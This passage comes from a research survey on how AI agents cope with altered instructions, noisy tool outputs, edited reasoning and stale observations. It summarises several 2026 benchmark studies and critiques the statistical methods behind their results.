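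The order of actions is no better as a warning. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents are more consistent in which actions they choose than in the order they take them, but part of this gap comes from how the scores are defined. Each action that appears in only one of two runs requires at least one edit, so a difference in the mix of actions always shows up as a difference in order too. Two runs can also contain the same actions in a different order. Under these definitions, the order score can never exceed the score for the mix. In the refund example, one of the three edits comes from the changed mix and the other two come from order alone. The informative part of the finding is therefore the size of the gap, which suggests that agents often take the same actions in a different order.

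The order of an agent's actions matters most when somebody has to audit its work. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied paths may be welcome in open-ended creative work, and suggest that evaluators can leave path measures out of the overall consistency score for such work.

Raj and colleagues split path differences in the same way, into composition (which actions an agent takes) and ordering (their sequence). A score of 1 means the runs were identical. They tested two agents: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in the company's Codex scaffold, and Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, in the OpenHands scaffold. One perturbation moved the description of a SWE-bench problem from the prompt to a simulated issue tracker, where the agent had to look it up. Another reordered the column headers in databases for Spider2-DBT, a set of 64 data-processing tasks. A third replaced JSON output with XML in BFCL, a test of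 function calls.

| Agent and perturbation | Composition | Ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, issue tracker | 0.970 | 0.584 |
| OpenHands, issue tracker | 0.931 | 0.549 |
| OpenHands, XML output | 0.601 | 0.571 |

With the issue tracker, both agents used nearly the same mix of tools as before but in a different order, and OpenHands solved only about 25% of the tasks. With XML, the mix of tools changed as well, and OpenHands solved only 0.1% because it produced malformed XML that the software could not read. The ordering scores for these two failures are almost the same (0.549 and 0.571), so only the composition score, which reflects the mix of tools, distinguishes an agent that reordered its work from one whose usual strategy no longer worked.

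The database tasks showed the opposite pattern. Codex's composition scores on Spider2-DBT were between 0.96 and 0.98, but its accuracy was low, and Raj and colleagues conclude that the agent was consistently wrong. The stability of an agent's path is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it will succeed.

In the working paper, Raj and colleagues also examine when in a run the differences occur. They consider early differences less worrying than late ones because an agent often explores at first, so they calculated a second ordering score that gives more weight to late edits. For Codex with the issue tracker, the second score was 0.736, compared with 0.584 for the first, because most differences came early. For OpenHands with reordered database headers, the second score was lower, at 0.358 compared with 0.431, because the runs were still diverging while the agent assembled its final results.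 The researchers recommend steadier planning at the start for coding agents and checks near the end for data agents.

That advice assumes that late differences do more harm, but the weighted scores don't show whether they lead to more failures. The Django pair is a possible counterexample, since the runs diverged at token 94 and one of them failed. The pair also shows a limit of comparing actions by name. Both runs first called the command-line tool with the same search program, but one searched a single file and the other a whole directory. A measure that recorded only the tool's name would treat these actions as identical. Raj and colleagues found the same problem in their data, where two calls to one tool could differ only in an optional setting, and they call for measures that include the content of each command. Without such measures, agents that work mostly through a command line will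 get high composition scores whatever commands they run.

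## Changes to an agent's instructions, context and tools

An agent reads much more than its user's request. Before acting, an airline agent may also read a manual of refund rules, a summary of yesterday's conversation with the same passenger, and a description of each tool it can call. An error or omission in any of these is present from the first step.

Some changes to these inputs leave the task the same, while others destroy information the agent needs. Adding a long story about the passenger's holiday to a refund request is a meaning-preserving perturbation, like a paraphrase, because the right refund is the same and the agent can still calculate it from what it has. Deleting the booking number means the agent has to look it up or ask for it. If the manual gives last year's cancellation fee, the agent can pay the right sum only by checking the fee elsewhere. These last two changes test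 whether the agent checks and asks, as well as whether it is stable.

### How AgentPerturb alters a task

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) changes one input at a time before the run begins. It distinguishes four inputs and three types of change, and illustrates the 12 combinations with a coding task.

| Input | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User request | Leaves out how long a cache should keep data | Adds an earlier, unrelated request | Names another branch of the code |
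| Procedures | Omits a required approval | Keeps an obsolete review process beside the current one | Says to merge code before testing it |
| Carried-over context | Drops the error message needed for the diagnosis | Adds discussion of another project | Attributes a setting to the wrong module |
| Tool descriptions | Hides a required argument | Lists duplicate names for one operation | Spells a tool's name differently from the server |

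A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picks an input and a type of change that suit the task. A model then rewrites that input under fixed rules. Numbers, dates, names and the expected answer must keep their meaning. An edit that adds redundant text to the request can add 300 or more words of backstory. When an edit removes something the agent needs, the researchers adapt the scoring so that the agent can ask a simulated user for it. Finally, a separate model checks that only one input changed, that the goal is the same, that at least one route to the answer remains, and that the task still runs.

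The paper relies on language models for all judgments about meaning and reports no human check like the one Faghih and colleagues did on their paraphrases. One of its examples seems to break the rules, because if the request names another branch, an agent that puts the code there has done what the user asked.

Xu and colleagues used 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, *APEX-Agents*, 2026) contains work by investment bankers, consultants and lawyers in simulated offices full of files, and in these tests runs on it could earn partial credit. Toolathlon (*The Tool Decathlon*, 2025) has long tasks across 32 software applications, and each run passes or fails. Ten models, all in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, ran every task once unaltered and once with each of the 12 edits, which makes 300 altered runs per model on each benchmark.

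### How far the scores fell

Every model scored lower on the altered tasks. The losses in the table are percentages of the model's own unaltered score.

| Model | APEX-Agents, unaltered | Altered | Loss | Toolathlon, unaltered | Altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
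| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |
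| Average score | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best unaltered score on APEX-Agents but lost nearly half of it, while GPT-5.6 Sol started slightly lower and kept almost all of its score. The average score fell by 15.3 points on APEX-Agents and 6.6 points on Toolathlon. The relative loss was larger on Toolathlon only because its unaltered scores were low.

Each model ran each version of a task only once, so there were no reruns to show how much results vary when nothing changes. On these benchmarks, they can vary considerably. Vidgen and colleagues ran every APEX-Agents task eight times per model without changing anything. Gemini 3 Flash, then the best model, fully solved 24.0% of tasks on an average attempt but only 13.4% on all eight attempts, so about 44% of its successes came on tasks that it failed at least once.

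Chance is still a poor explanation for the average losses. Together, the ten models made 250 unaltered runs on each benchmark, so random variation between runs would give the average score a standard error of less than 3 points. Individual models' results are much less certain. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's loss of 4.3 points on Toolathlon is equivalent to about one task in 25.

The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Toolathlon also point to a real effect. The model solved seven of the 25 unaltered tasks and failed 20 of the 84 altered versions of those seven, which leaves 64 successes. Its overall altered score of 21.4% also corresponds to about 64 successes, so it must have solved almost none of the altered versions of the 18 tasks it had first failed. If luck had decided many of these tasks, the model should have succeeded in some of the 216 altered runs of those 18.

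The choice of tasks is a bigger weakness. Xu and colleagues describe their 25 APEX-Agents tasks as the whole benchmark, but Vidgen and colleagues released 480. Xu and colleagues also count 79 tasks in *The Tool Decathlon*, which lists 108, and they kept only the 25 for which all 13 versions finished within their computing budget. This probably left out long tasks, including some on which an edit sent the agent into endless retries. One reported score, 34.0, is unexplained, because 25 pass-or-fail tasks run once each can only produce multiples of 4. The percentages are best read as results for these 50 tasks, not as estimates of the loss on other tasks.

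More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak. Xu and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation on either benchmark between a model's loss and its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability. The three highest-scoring models lost less than half as much as the others on average. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the index but lost 4.4% and 46.6% on APEX-Agents. Most of the index scores are for each model family's highest effort setting, which may not be the setting used in the tests.

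### Which inputs did the most damage

On APEX-Agents, changes to procedures hurt performance most among the four inputs, and redundant information hurt it most among the three types of change. On Toolathlon, performance suffered mainly when information was missing from the user's request. One possible reason is that, as *The Tool Decathlon* explains, the benchmark's requests are deliberately vague to resemble those of real users. Removing another detail may leave the agent with very little information to work from.

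This breakdown covers only five models. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max account for about 83% of the points the five lost, so the benchmark's apparent weak spot may mostly reflect those two models. The Toolathlon losses were spread much more evenly. Xu and colleagues also argue that the input affected matters more than the type of change, but the evidence for this is thin. The damage from two edits to the same input had an average correlation of 0.45 across tasks, compared with 0.37 for edits of the same type and 0.39 for edits that shared neither.

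Xu and colleagues sorted 67 edits to the tool descriptions given to Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High by how much each edit changed. Rewriting a description, for instance to claim that a file reader opens only certain kinds of file, lowered the success rate by 21.1 points. Removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 points, and adding a fake one lowered it by 4.3. They suggest that a false description does more harm because the tool still works, so no error message alerts the agent. This is plausible, but the groups were small. The 21.1-point drop, on 19 edits, is a net loss of four runs, and each of the smaller drops is a net loss of one.

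### From a missing number to a wrong answer

One APEX-Agents task asks how much enterprise value an acquisition would add to the buyer. Enterprise value is the worth of a whole company, including its debt, and analysts often estimate it as a multiple of EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). Suppose the market values the buyer at *X* times its EBITDA, and the buyer pays *Y* times the EBITDA *Z* of the company it acquires. Those earnings cost *Y* × *Z* and are worth *X* × *Z* once they belong to the buyer. In millions of dollars, the added value is

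(*X* − *Y*) × *Z* = (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6

The edit deleted the 17.1 from a plan in the carried-over conversation. The agent could still have found it, since the figure appeared twice in a slide deck among its files. The request also told it to hold the buyer's multiples constant, which was a sign that the calculation needed them. But the agent searched the deck only for the EBITDA figure that its instructions mentioned, and dismissed the remark about multiples as irrelevant. It then multiplied the two numbers it had:

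4.5 × 466 = 2,097.0

This is the acquisition's price, not the value it adds. The agent didn't reread the deck or ask the user for the missing multiple, although the adapted scoring would have accepted a question.

The arithmetic was correct, and the mistake came from treating an incomplete plan as complete. A careful analyst might have caught it by asking why a calculation of added value used only one multiple. It is less clear how much of the failure the deletion caused. APEX-Agents tasks have no earlier conversation, so a model generated one for these tests, and the paper doesn't report whether the unaltered runs also included that conversation. If they didn't, the two runs differed in more than the missing number.

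### What the agent noticed

Xu and colleagues examined all 30 pairs of runs, 20 from Toolathlon and 10 from APEX-Agents, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the unaltered task and failed on the altered one. In 27 of the failed runs, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In two others, it expressed a passing doubt. In the remaining run, the agent stated a problem clearly, decided it couldn't finish and stopped, without asking the user or rechecking the source. It never suspected that its instructions, context or tools were at fault.

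In 13 runs, the most common pattern, the agent's first error was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the answer. In the other runs, it first went wrong by reversing a professional judgment, inventing an identifier, writing faulty code, leaving out a requirement or giving up. In another traced case, the carried-over plan directed the agent to an internal policy note instead of past company filings. The agent then relied on a lawyer's draft memo, never opened the final version, and wrongly concluded that the client had to make another filing.

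The audit covered only failed runs, so it shows what unnoticed errors look like but not how often the agent notices a bad input. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed about 64 altered versions of the Toolathlon tasks it had solved. If it spotted and corrected a false input in some of them, the audit would not have recorded it. Some edits only added irrelevant text, so they gave the agent no false input to notice.

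The audit also explains little of the model's drop in score on APEX-Agents. Losing 41 points over 300 runs is equivalent to losing full credit on 123 runs, and the ten audited failures can account for at most ten of those. The rest of the loss may come from runs that earned partial credit, which nobody examined.

### The cost of runs that still succeed

An agent may still complete a task after an input is altered but use more tokens to do it. Xu and colleagues measured this for Hunyuan-3-High only. Its successful runs used 73% more tokens on average when an input had been changed, and the number of successes per million tokens fell by 44%. The median number of tokens per successful run hardly changed, so a few very long runs caused the increase in the average.

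Successful runs with incorrect tool descriptions used the most resources. A traced run with a similar fault shows how this can happen. Its carried-over plan named a folder that didn't exist, a search function that wasn't available and the wrong tool for opening documents. The plan also included an instruction to check the real tool definitions, but the agent didn't follow it. The agent guessed at formats until a call worked at step 6, while the unaltered run made the same call at step 2.

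### When missing information makes a different task

When a task is missing a vital number, sometimes no agent could succeed without asking for it, so a wrong answer there is a different kind of failure from a wrong answer to a paraphrase. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from tasks, ran agents on each shortened version several times, and classified the deletions by the results. A deletion is benign if every run succeeds, divergent if only some runs succeed, and outcome-critical if every run fails. A deletion can also create a new task. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent can carry out the new instruction perfectly and still fail the original test.

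The researchers tried 233 deletions on TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm. Of these, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 18 were new tasks and 15 were benign. The procedure favoured details that a model had rated important and hard to guess, so random deletions would do less harm. Agents rarely completed these tasks in full even with complete instructions, which makes some deletions look more critical than they were.

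Letting the agent ask questions recovered much of the loss. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 87% of the original tasks in at least one of three attempts. When one detail was removed, it solved 44.7% without a way to ask about it and 76.3% with a tool for questioning a simulated user. The size of the drop reflects the researchers' choice to make half the deletions outcome-critical. The recovery is more informative because it shows that much of the loss came from missing knowledge, not an inability to do the work.

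In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) separate three kinds of missing or ambiguous information. They prepared seven versions of each of 48 tasks and ran each version three times with every pairing of five models and four scaffolds, for a total of 20,160 runs. Unclear goals lowered the share of tasks completed by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context raised token use by an average of 66,600 tokens. Unclear rules lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered the share of runs that obeyed the rules by 73.0 points. The scoring applied the original rules even when the agent had never seen them, so the 73.0-point drop mostly measures whether agents guess unstated limits or ask about them.

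The two studies differ on whether vague information is better than missing information. Huang and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often with missing information than with ambiguous information, whether it concerned goals, context or rules. Pu and colleagues observed that vague wording such as "the file" could be especially harmful, because it led agents to make confident wrong assumptions when missing information might have prompted them to ask a question. Both findings may be right, since the ambiguous versions in *AM-Bench* still narrowed the choice to a few readings, while "the file" hardly narrows it at all.

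AgentPerturb's average loss combines the losses from missing, false and irrelevant information, which call for different behaviour. An agent should ask for or look up what is missing, check what is false, and ignore what is irrelevant. Only the loss from irrelevant information is comparable with the paraphrase results.

### Noisy requests and tool results

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, also altered users' requests, but they changed what tools return during a run rather than how the tools are described. They tested 24 models four times per task on customer-service and shopping tasks from τ²-bench (a successor to τ-bench) and VitaBench, and on questions that require searching. Performance fell by 20.8% on average.

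In one example, a tool correctly reports that a passenger flying economy has one bag. One altered version replaces this result with a server error. Others omit the cabin class, falsely list three bags in first class, add a note that people on similar routes can often bring extra luggage, or add timestamps and log numbers. The timestamps don't change the solution. When the tool falsely reports three bags, the agent can succeed only if it has another way to find the right number.

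The table shows success rates on retail tasks, in percent.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 79.5 |
| Request: vague | 55.2 | 59.8 |
| Request: contradictory | 59.1 | 63.6 |
| Request: redundant | 64.8 | 69.4 |
| Tool result: error message | 34.8 | 39.3 |
| Tool result: incomplete | 40.8 | 45.3 |
| Tool result: false | 49.9 | 55.5 |
| Tool result: misleading note | 54.5 | 58.1 |
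| Tool result: redundant | 66.7 | 72.4 |

Tool noise hurt nearly all models more than noisy requests did. Wang and colleagues explain that a model can often guess what a badly worded request means, but it can't work out the contents of a database it failed to read.

These figures probably overstate the effect of everyday noise, because the researchers automatically tuned the instructions of the model that wrote the noise to disrupt OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while leaving the tasks solvable. Yet o3 lost the smallest share of its score on τ²-bench under both kinds of noise, so the tuning doesn't seem to have hurt o3 in particular. Wang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are less robust in most settings, but on τ²-bench, most models tested with reasoning both on and off lost a smaller share of their score to tool noise with it on. GLM-4.6, for example, lost 25% with reasoning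 and 35% without.

Some of the detailed results look like copying errors. On the in-store shopping tasks, all 16 models have identical scores with redundant tool results and on the unaltered tasks. On the airline tasks, the scores for one kind of altered request also match the unaltered scores for every model. Such matches would be very unlikely with four repeated runs of each condition, so the retail figures are a safer guide.

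### Extra information that leaves the answer alone

AgentNoiseBench suggests that redundant additions do limited harm, but in AgentPerturb they were the most damaging type of change on APEX-Agents. The additions differed greatly in size. In AgentNoiseBench's examples, the user repeats the question or the tool returns a few extra fields. AgentPerturb could add hundreds of words of backstory, or several fake tools that resemble the real ones.

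Besides distracting the agent, some of AgentPerturb's additions gave it a conflict to resolve that wasn't in the original task, though the correct answer stayed the same. When an obsolete review process appears beside the current one, the agent has to decide which applies, and if it calls a fake tool, the call will fail. Zhang and colleagues showed that purely irrelevant text can be harmful too, by placing nonsense before single questions.

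Many coding teams keep a file, often called AGENTS.md, with general instructions that an agent reads before every task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) compared coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex with and without these files. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that context files already in use by teams did not improve task success and raised costs by about 20%, even though the agents followed the files' instructions. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable gain in correctness on three Python projects, although its experiments could have missed a gain of up to 10 to 15 points. One way of selecting the context did reduce how often agents needlessly ran a project's full test suite.

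## Whether models recover when a step is changed

The faulty manuals, requests and tool descriptions discussed so far were in place before the agent took its first action. Faults also arise during a run, when a model makes a mistake in its working or a tool returns an outdated result. Long runs have so many chances for such faults that hardly any of these runs would succeed if every fault caused failure. Success therefore depends on both how often a run goes wrong and how often it recovers.

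### A two-state model of recovery

Suppose that a run is always either on course or off course. At each step, a run that is on course leaves with probability *a*, and a run that is off course returns with probability *b*. If *c*ₖ is the chance of being on course after *k* steps, then

*c*ₖ₊₁ = (1 − *a*) · *c*ₖ + *b* · (1 − *c*ₖ)

For a run that starts on course, this gives

*c*ₖ = *b* / (*a* + *b*) + *a* / (*a* + *b*) · (1 − *a* − *b*)ᵏ

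The rates in the following table are illustrative, not measured.

| Chance of leaving per step | Chance of returning per step | On course after 50 steps | On course after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 0% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 5% | 72% | 71% |
| 2% | 30% | 94% | 94% |

If a model has a 2% chance of going off course at each step and never recovers, only about 36% of 50-step runs end on course. If it also has a 30% chance of returning at each step after going off course, about 94% do, and that share stays the same when the run is ten times longer. Even a 5% chance of returning helps more than halving the chance of going off course.

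The model assumes that the chances at each step don't depend on what happened before. Real runs break this assumption in several ways. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as paying a refund or overwriting a file that has no copy. If one departure in five were irreversible, the 94% in the last row would fall to 78%. Wrong text also stays in the record, so returning may get harder the longer a run has been off course. And a task hard enough to cause one mistake will often cause another.

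The model also predicts that late faults do the most harm. With the rates in the last row, a run pushed off course ten steps before the end has a 92% chance of finishing on course, but a run pushed off two steps before the end has only a 50% chance. In tests on written reasoning, however, late faults usually did the least harm.

### Editing a model's own reasoning

Researchers can stop a reasoning model partway through its working, change what it has written, and let it continue. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran the most extensive test of this kind in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, using nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science questions and 326 logic puzzles, keeping only items every model had solved. They cut each model's reasoning at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its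 length, made one of seven edits, and had the same model continue from there eight times with random sampling.

Six of the edits changed the reasoning only at the point where it was cut. Three of these added a correct step by another model, a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. One scrambled the last step with random characters, and two replaced it with either a Wikipedia paragraph or the opening of a chain of reasoning about something else. The seventh paraphrased all the reasoning up to the cut. The table shows the share of continuations that reached the right answer on the mathematics problems, averaged over the nine models. The last column gives the median change in reasoning length from the original run, excluding the inserted text.

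| Edit | Edit at 10% | Edit at 90% | Lowest model at 10% | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 96.1% | 98.1% | 82.9% | +20% |
| Correct step by another model | 96.0% | 98.5% | 85.1% | +6% |
| Wrong step | 95.3% | 98.1% | 81.6% | +16% |
| Random characters | 93.0% | 96.7% | 80.2% | +18% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 90.7% | 92.3% | 73.0% | +158% |
| Paraphrase of the reasoning so far | 86.5% | 96.3% | 77.9% | −37% |
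| Opening of unrelated reasoning | 86.2% | 93.5% | 48.7% | +35% |

One problem asked for a two-digit number that satisfies a condition when a 5 is written in front of it. The inserted false fact was an invented rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by nine. A 14-billion-parameter model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right", went back to the condition in the problem and set up the correct equation.

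A model that solves a problem once will not necessarily solve it again, so some errors after an edit may have other causes. Von Recum and colleagues attribute these errors to the edit because each model had already solved every problem. Their results include no plain rerun, but the correct step by another model is the closest substitute, since it leaves the reasoning valid. On average, accuracy was no lower after the false fact than after this correct step, and less than one percentage point lower after the wrong step. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus got only 92% right after an early correct step and 93% after an early false fact, so most of its failures were probably ordinary variation.

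Late edits did less harm than early ones on average, contrary to the two-state model. This is probably because a model has often worked out the answer by the time it has written 90% of its reasoning, and can refer back to it. The pattern doesn't hold for every model. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, got 84.7% right when the Wikipedia paragraph came early and 76.5% when it came late.

Larger models generally recovered better. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, had the lowest score after five of the seven early edits. But LG's EXAONE-Deep-32B, one of the largest, often failed to return to the problem after the opening of an unrelated chain of reasoning, scoring the 48.7% shown in the table. It got over 99% right after a wrong step or a false fact.

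In another test, the researchers cut a model's reasoning at 30%, edited it and gave it to a different model to continue. Success depended much more on the model that continued the reasoning than on the one that started it. QwQ-32B solved 97.1% of the problems in most of its attempts when it continued the smallest model's reasoning, compared with 99.3% when it continued its own. The smallest model solved 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's reasoning and 65.3% when it continued its own.

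The researchers also inserted up to five wrong steps into the same logic puzzle, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. Accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 95.0% after one wrong step to 88.1% after five. If each wrong step had independently caused 5% of runs to fail, only 77% would have succeeded. The same calculation predicts 10% for the smallest model, which got 45.6% right. The failures therefore occur largely on the same puzzles, which is one way real runs depart from the two-state model.

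Recovery often makes the reasoning longer. The Wikipedia paragraph more than doubled the length of the reasoning for six of the nine models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus distorts the averages because its reasoning became about five times as long even after a correct step, which required no recovery. The average increase after a correct step is 50% with that model included and 6% without it, so the medians in the table are more representative.

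### Doubt and writing style

Early paraphrases did far more damage than false facts, even though a paraphrase keeps the content of the reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to a loss of expressed doubt. They had a language model label whether each of the 20 sentences after an edit suggested that something in the earlier reasoning was wrong or irrelevant. In unedited reasoning, 15.3% of sentences did. The share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences, but after a paraphrase it was only 7.6%. The model that wrote the paraphrases had removed many of the hesitations, and the reasoning models continued in the same assured style.

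Faulty paraphrases are a weaker explanation. GPT-5.1 judged 93 of 100 sampled paraphrases of the mathematical reasoning equivalent to the original, so some did change the content. But an openly wrong step lowered scores by less than a point on average, so a few altered details should not lower them by nearly ten. The timing also fits an effect of style, since a paraphrase at 90% leaves the model little to write in the new style. It did much less harm than one at 10%, even though it rewrites much more text.

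To test whether doubt causes recovery, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each edit to the logic puzzles. When an early edit introduced the start of unrelated reasoning, adding "Wait" raised the share of puzzles that a model solved in most of its attempts by 20.5 points on average. After early paraphrases, the gain was only 3.0 points. So a prompt to reconsider helps most when the reasoning has gone off topic, and a lack of doubt may explain only part of the damage from paraphrasing. Shorter reasoning isn't necessarily worse. Paraphrasing shortened the reasoning of QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B by 44% and 22% on average, but both models still got 99% or more right after early paraphrases.

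### Corrupted working from outside

Mistakes did much more damage when Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave models a partial solution that someone else had written. They took the opening steps of reference solutions to GSM8K problems, corrupted them in one of five ways, and had 13 models, ranging from Ministral 3B to GPT-5.2, finish the solutions. Each model also completed the uncorrupted version as a control.

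One type of corruption changed the result of a calculation, so that a solution might contain 9 × 4 = 15. Small models lost 50% to 60% of accuracy, while large ones lost much less. In the baker's problem, a comparable error would be a first line with 26 rolls left at midday. A model that uses this number will answer 13, even if it makes no arithmetic errors of its own.

The other corruptions did less harm. Correctly converting minutes to seconds partway through lowered even mid-sized models' accuracy by more than 5%. With 100 problems per type of change, that is about five answers. Missing steps lowered small models' accuracy by about 10%, as did a false equation attributed to the problem's author. Redundant remarks lowered accuracy by between 0% and 6%, but the printed example gives away the answer. The model must find a woman's age, and the remark mentions that she is 19. If other remarks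 also give away answers, the measured loss is smaller than the real one.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that models check their own reasoning better than reasoning from other sources. Von Recum and colleagues tested models trained to write long reasoning, used only problems those models had solved, and added the wrong step to an otherwise intact chain. Aravindan and Kejriwal replaced a number that the rest of the solution needed, in a text only a few lines long. Their test of missing steps also ended with "Therefore, the answer is:", which leaves little room for working out the missing part. A direct comparison would give one model the same error in its own reasoning and in reasoning from another source.

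### Old and missing observations in an agent's run

An agent relies on what its tools and surroundings report, so it can go wrong without making a mistake itself. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B with greedy decoding in ALFWorld, a simulation in which an agent does household tasks by typing commands and reading descriptions of what it sees. A quarter of the way through each run, the scaffold altered one observation without changing the simulated house. It either showed the agent the observation from one or two actions earlier or said that no observation was available.

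The agent completed 81.3% of 75 test tasks when all observations were correct. It completed 68.0% when one observation was a single action out of date, and 60.0% when one was two actions out of date. When an observation was missing, it completed 72.0%, nine tasks more than with the two-action delay. Missing information may have done less harm because the agent received a message indicating that something was wrong, whereas an outdated observation looks like a normal one.

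A scaffold can try to repair the damage with a refresh, in which it issues an extra "look" command and adds the current observation to the record. To measure the effect, Xiao and colleagues copied each run at the moment of decision, refreshed one copy and let the other continue. They call it a rescue if only the refreshed copy succeeds and a harm if only the other one does. The net effect is

change in success rate = (rescues − harms) / tasks

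In 106 tasks where the observation was two actions out of date, refreshing it changed 27 outcomes, turning 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. The success rate rose by 6.6 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to 16.0). When the observation was already correct, refreshing it turned 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures, lowering the success rate by 3.8 points. In a second group of 100 tasks, refreshing raised the success rate by 4 points when the observation was old and made no net difference when it was correct.

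Accurate information could ruin a successful run, and another experiment suggests that the information itself often did not matter. On 67 tasks with old observations, the researchers compared a normal refresh with one that issued the same command but hid the result from the agent. The normal refresh rescued ten tasks, and the hidden one rescued eight of the same ten. Asking the agent to reconsider its plan produced a net gain of only one task.

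The extra command changes the record even when its result is hidden, and under greedy decoding any change to the record can change what the agent does next. Some failing runs will then succeed and some successful ones will fail, as if the agent had tried the remaining steps again. This would explain why some runs were rescued without new information and why some with correct observations were harmed. Xiao and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. To do so, they would have needed to add an irrelevant line to the record without querying the simulation. Their analysis of runs that originally succeeded is especially vulnerable to this effect, because with correct observations those runs could only stay successful or get worse.

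A useful recovery policy has to decide when to act. Xiao and colleagues trained simple statistical models on the paired runs to estimate *p*₀, the chance of success if the agent continues, and *p*₁, the chance of success after a refresh. Their router, CIR, scores a refresh as

*u* = (1 − *p*₀) · *p*₁ − λ · *p*₀ · (1 − *p*₁)

where λ sets the weight given to possible harm. With λ = 1, the score is simply *p*₁ − *p*₀. The researchers used λ = 2. If *p*₀ is 0.6 and *p*₁ is 0.7, the score is 0.28 − 2 × 0.18 = −0.08, so the router leaves the run alone even though a refresh would raise the predicted chance of success. It also requires a separate detector to be fairly sure that the agent has received a faulty observation.

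| Observation | Success without refresh | Success with the router | Rescues | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.3% | 81.3% | 0 | 0 |
| One action old | 68.0% | 69.3% | 1 | 0 |
| Two actions old | 60.0% | 69.3% | 9 | 2 |
| Missing | 72.0% | 73.3% | 1 | 0 |

The router raised success from 70.3% to 73.3% over all 300 test runs. A simpler policy that refreshed about as often, but only looked for suspicious observations, gained 2.0 points with 6 rescues and no harms. The router beat this policy by one point, with an interval from −0.7 to 2.7, so it remains unproven that predicting outcomes helps beyond detecting faults. The results cover one model in one simulated setting.

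### Returning a computer to an earlier state

Agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard can do damage that looking at the screen again won't repair, such as closing a document or changing a setting. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents can undo what went wrong. They collected successful runs on OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, two benchmarks of ordinary office and system tasks, and kept those that still succeeded when a program replayed them three times. They then replayed each run up to a chosen step and told an agent to take it off course.

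Most of the tests used one deliberately wrong action, or two for GPT-5.4, and a harder version used five. The researchers kept only cases that then failed the benchmark's check, and in the shorter tests they also removed cases where the screen had barely changed. These errors are therefore larger and more visible than a changed word or an old observation.

The agent then had up to ten steps to recover. It counted as recovered if the screen matched the earlier one almost exactly and replaying the remaining actions of the original run from there still completed the task. The second condition catches changes that don't show on the screen, such as an altered configuration file.

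When the agents simply carried on with the task, they rarely returned to the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained for computer use, did so in less than 1% of cases. When the researchers showed the agents the earlier screen and told them to restore it, the success rate was 17.9 points higher on average. General models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 improved most, and models trained to complete computer tasks improved least. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on runs that only move forward may weaken a model's ability to go back.

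The low figures, including the rate of less than 1%, show that these agents seldom retrace their steps unprompted after an error, though they may still finish the task. An agent that opens the wrong menu, ignores it and finishes the job another way has recovered in the sense that matters to a user, but this test would count it as a failure because it never restored the earlier screen. The test therefore doesn't measure how often agents recover without going back.

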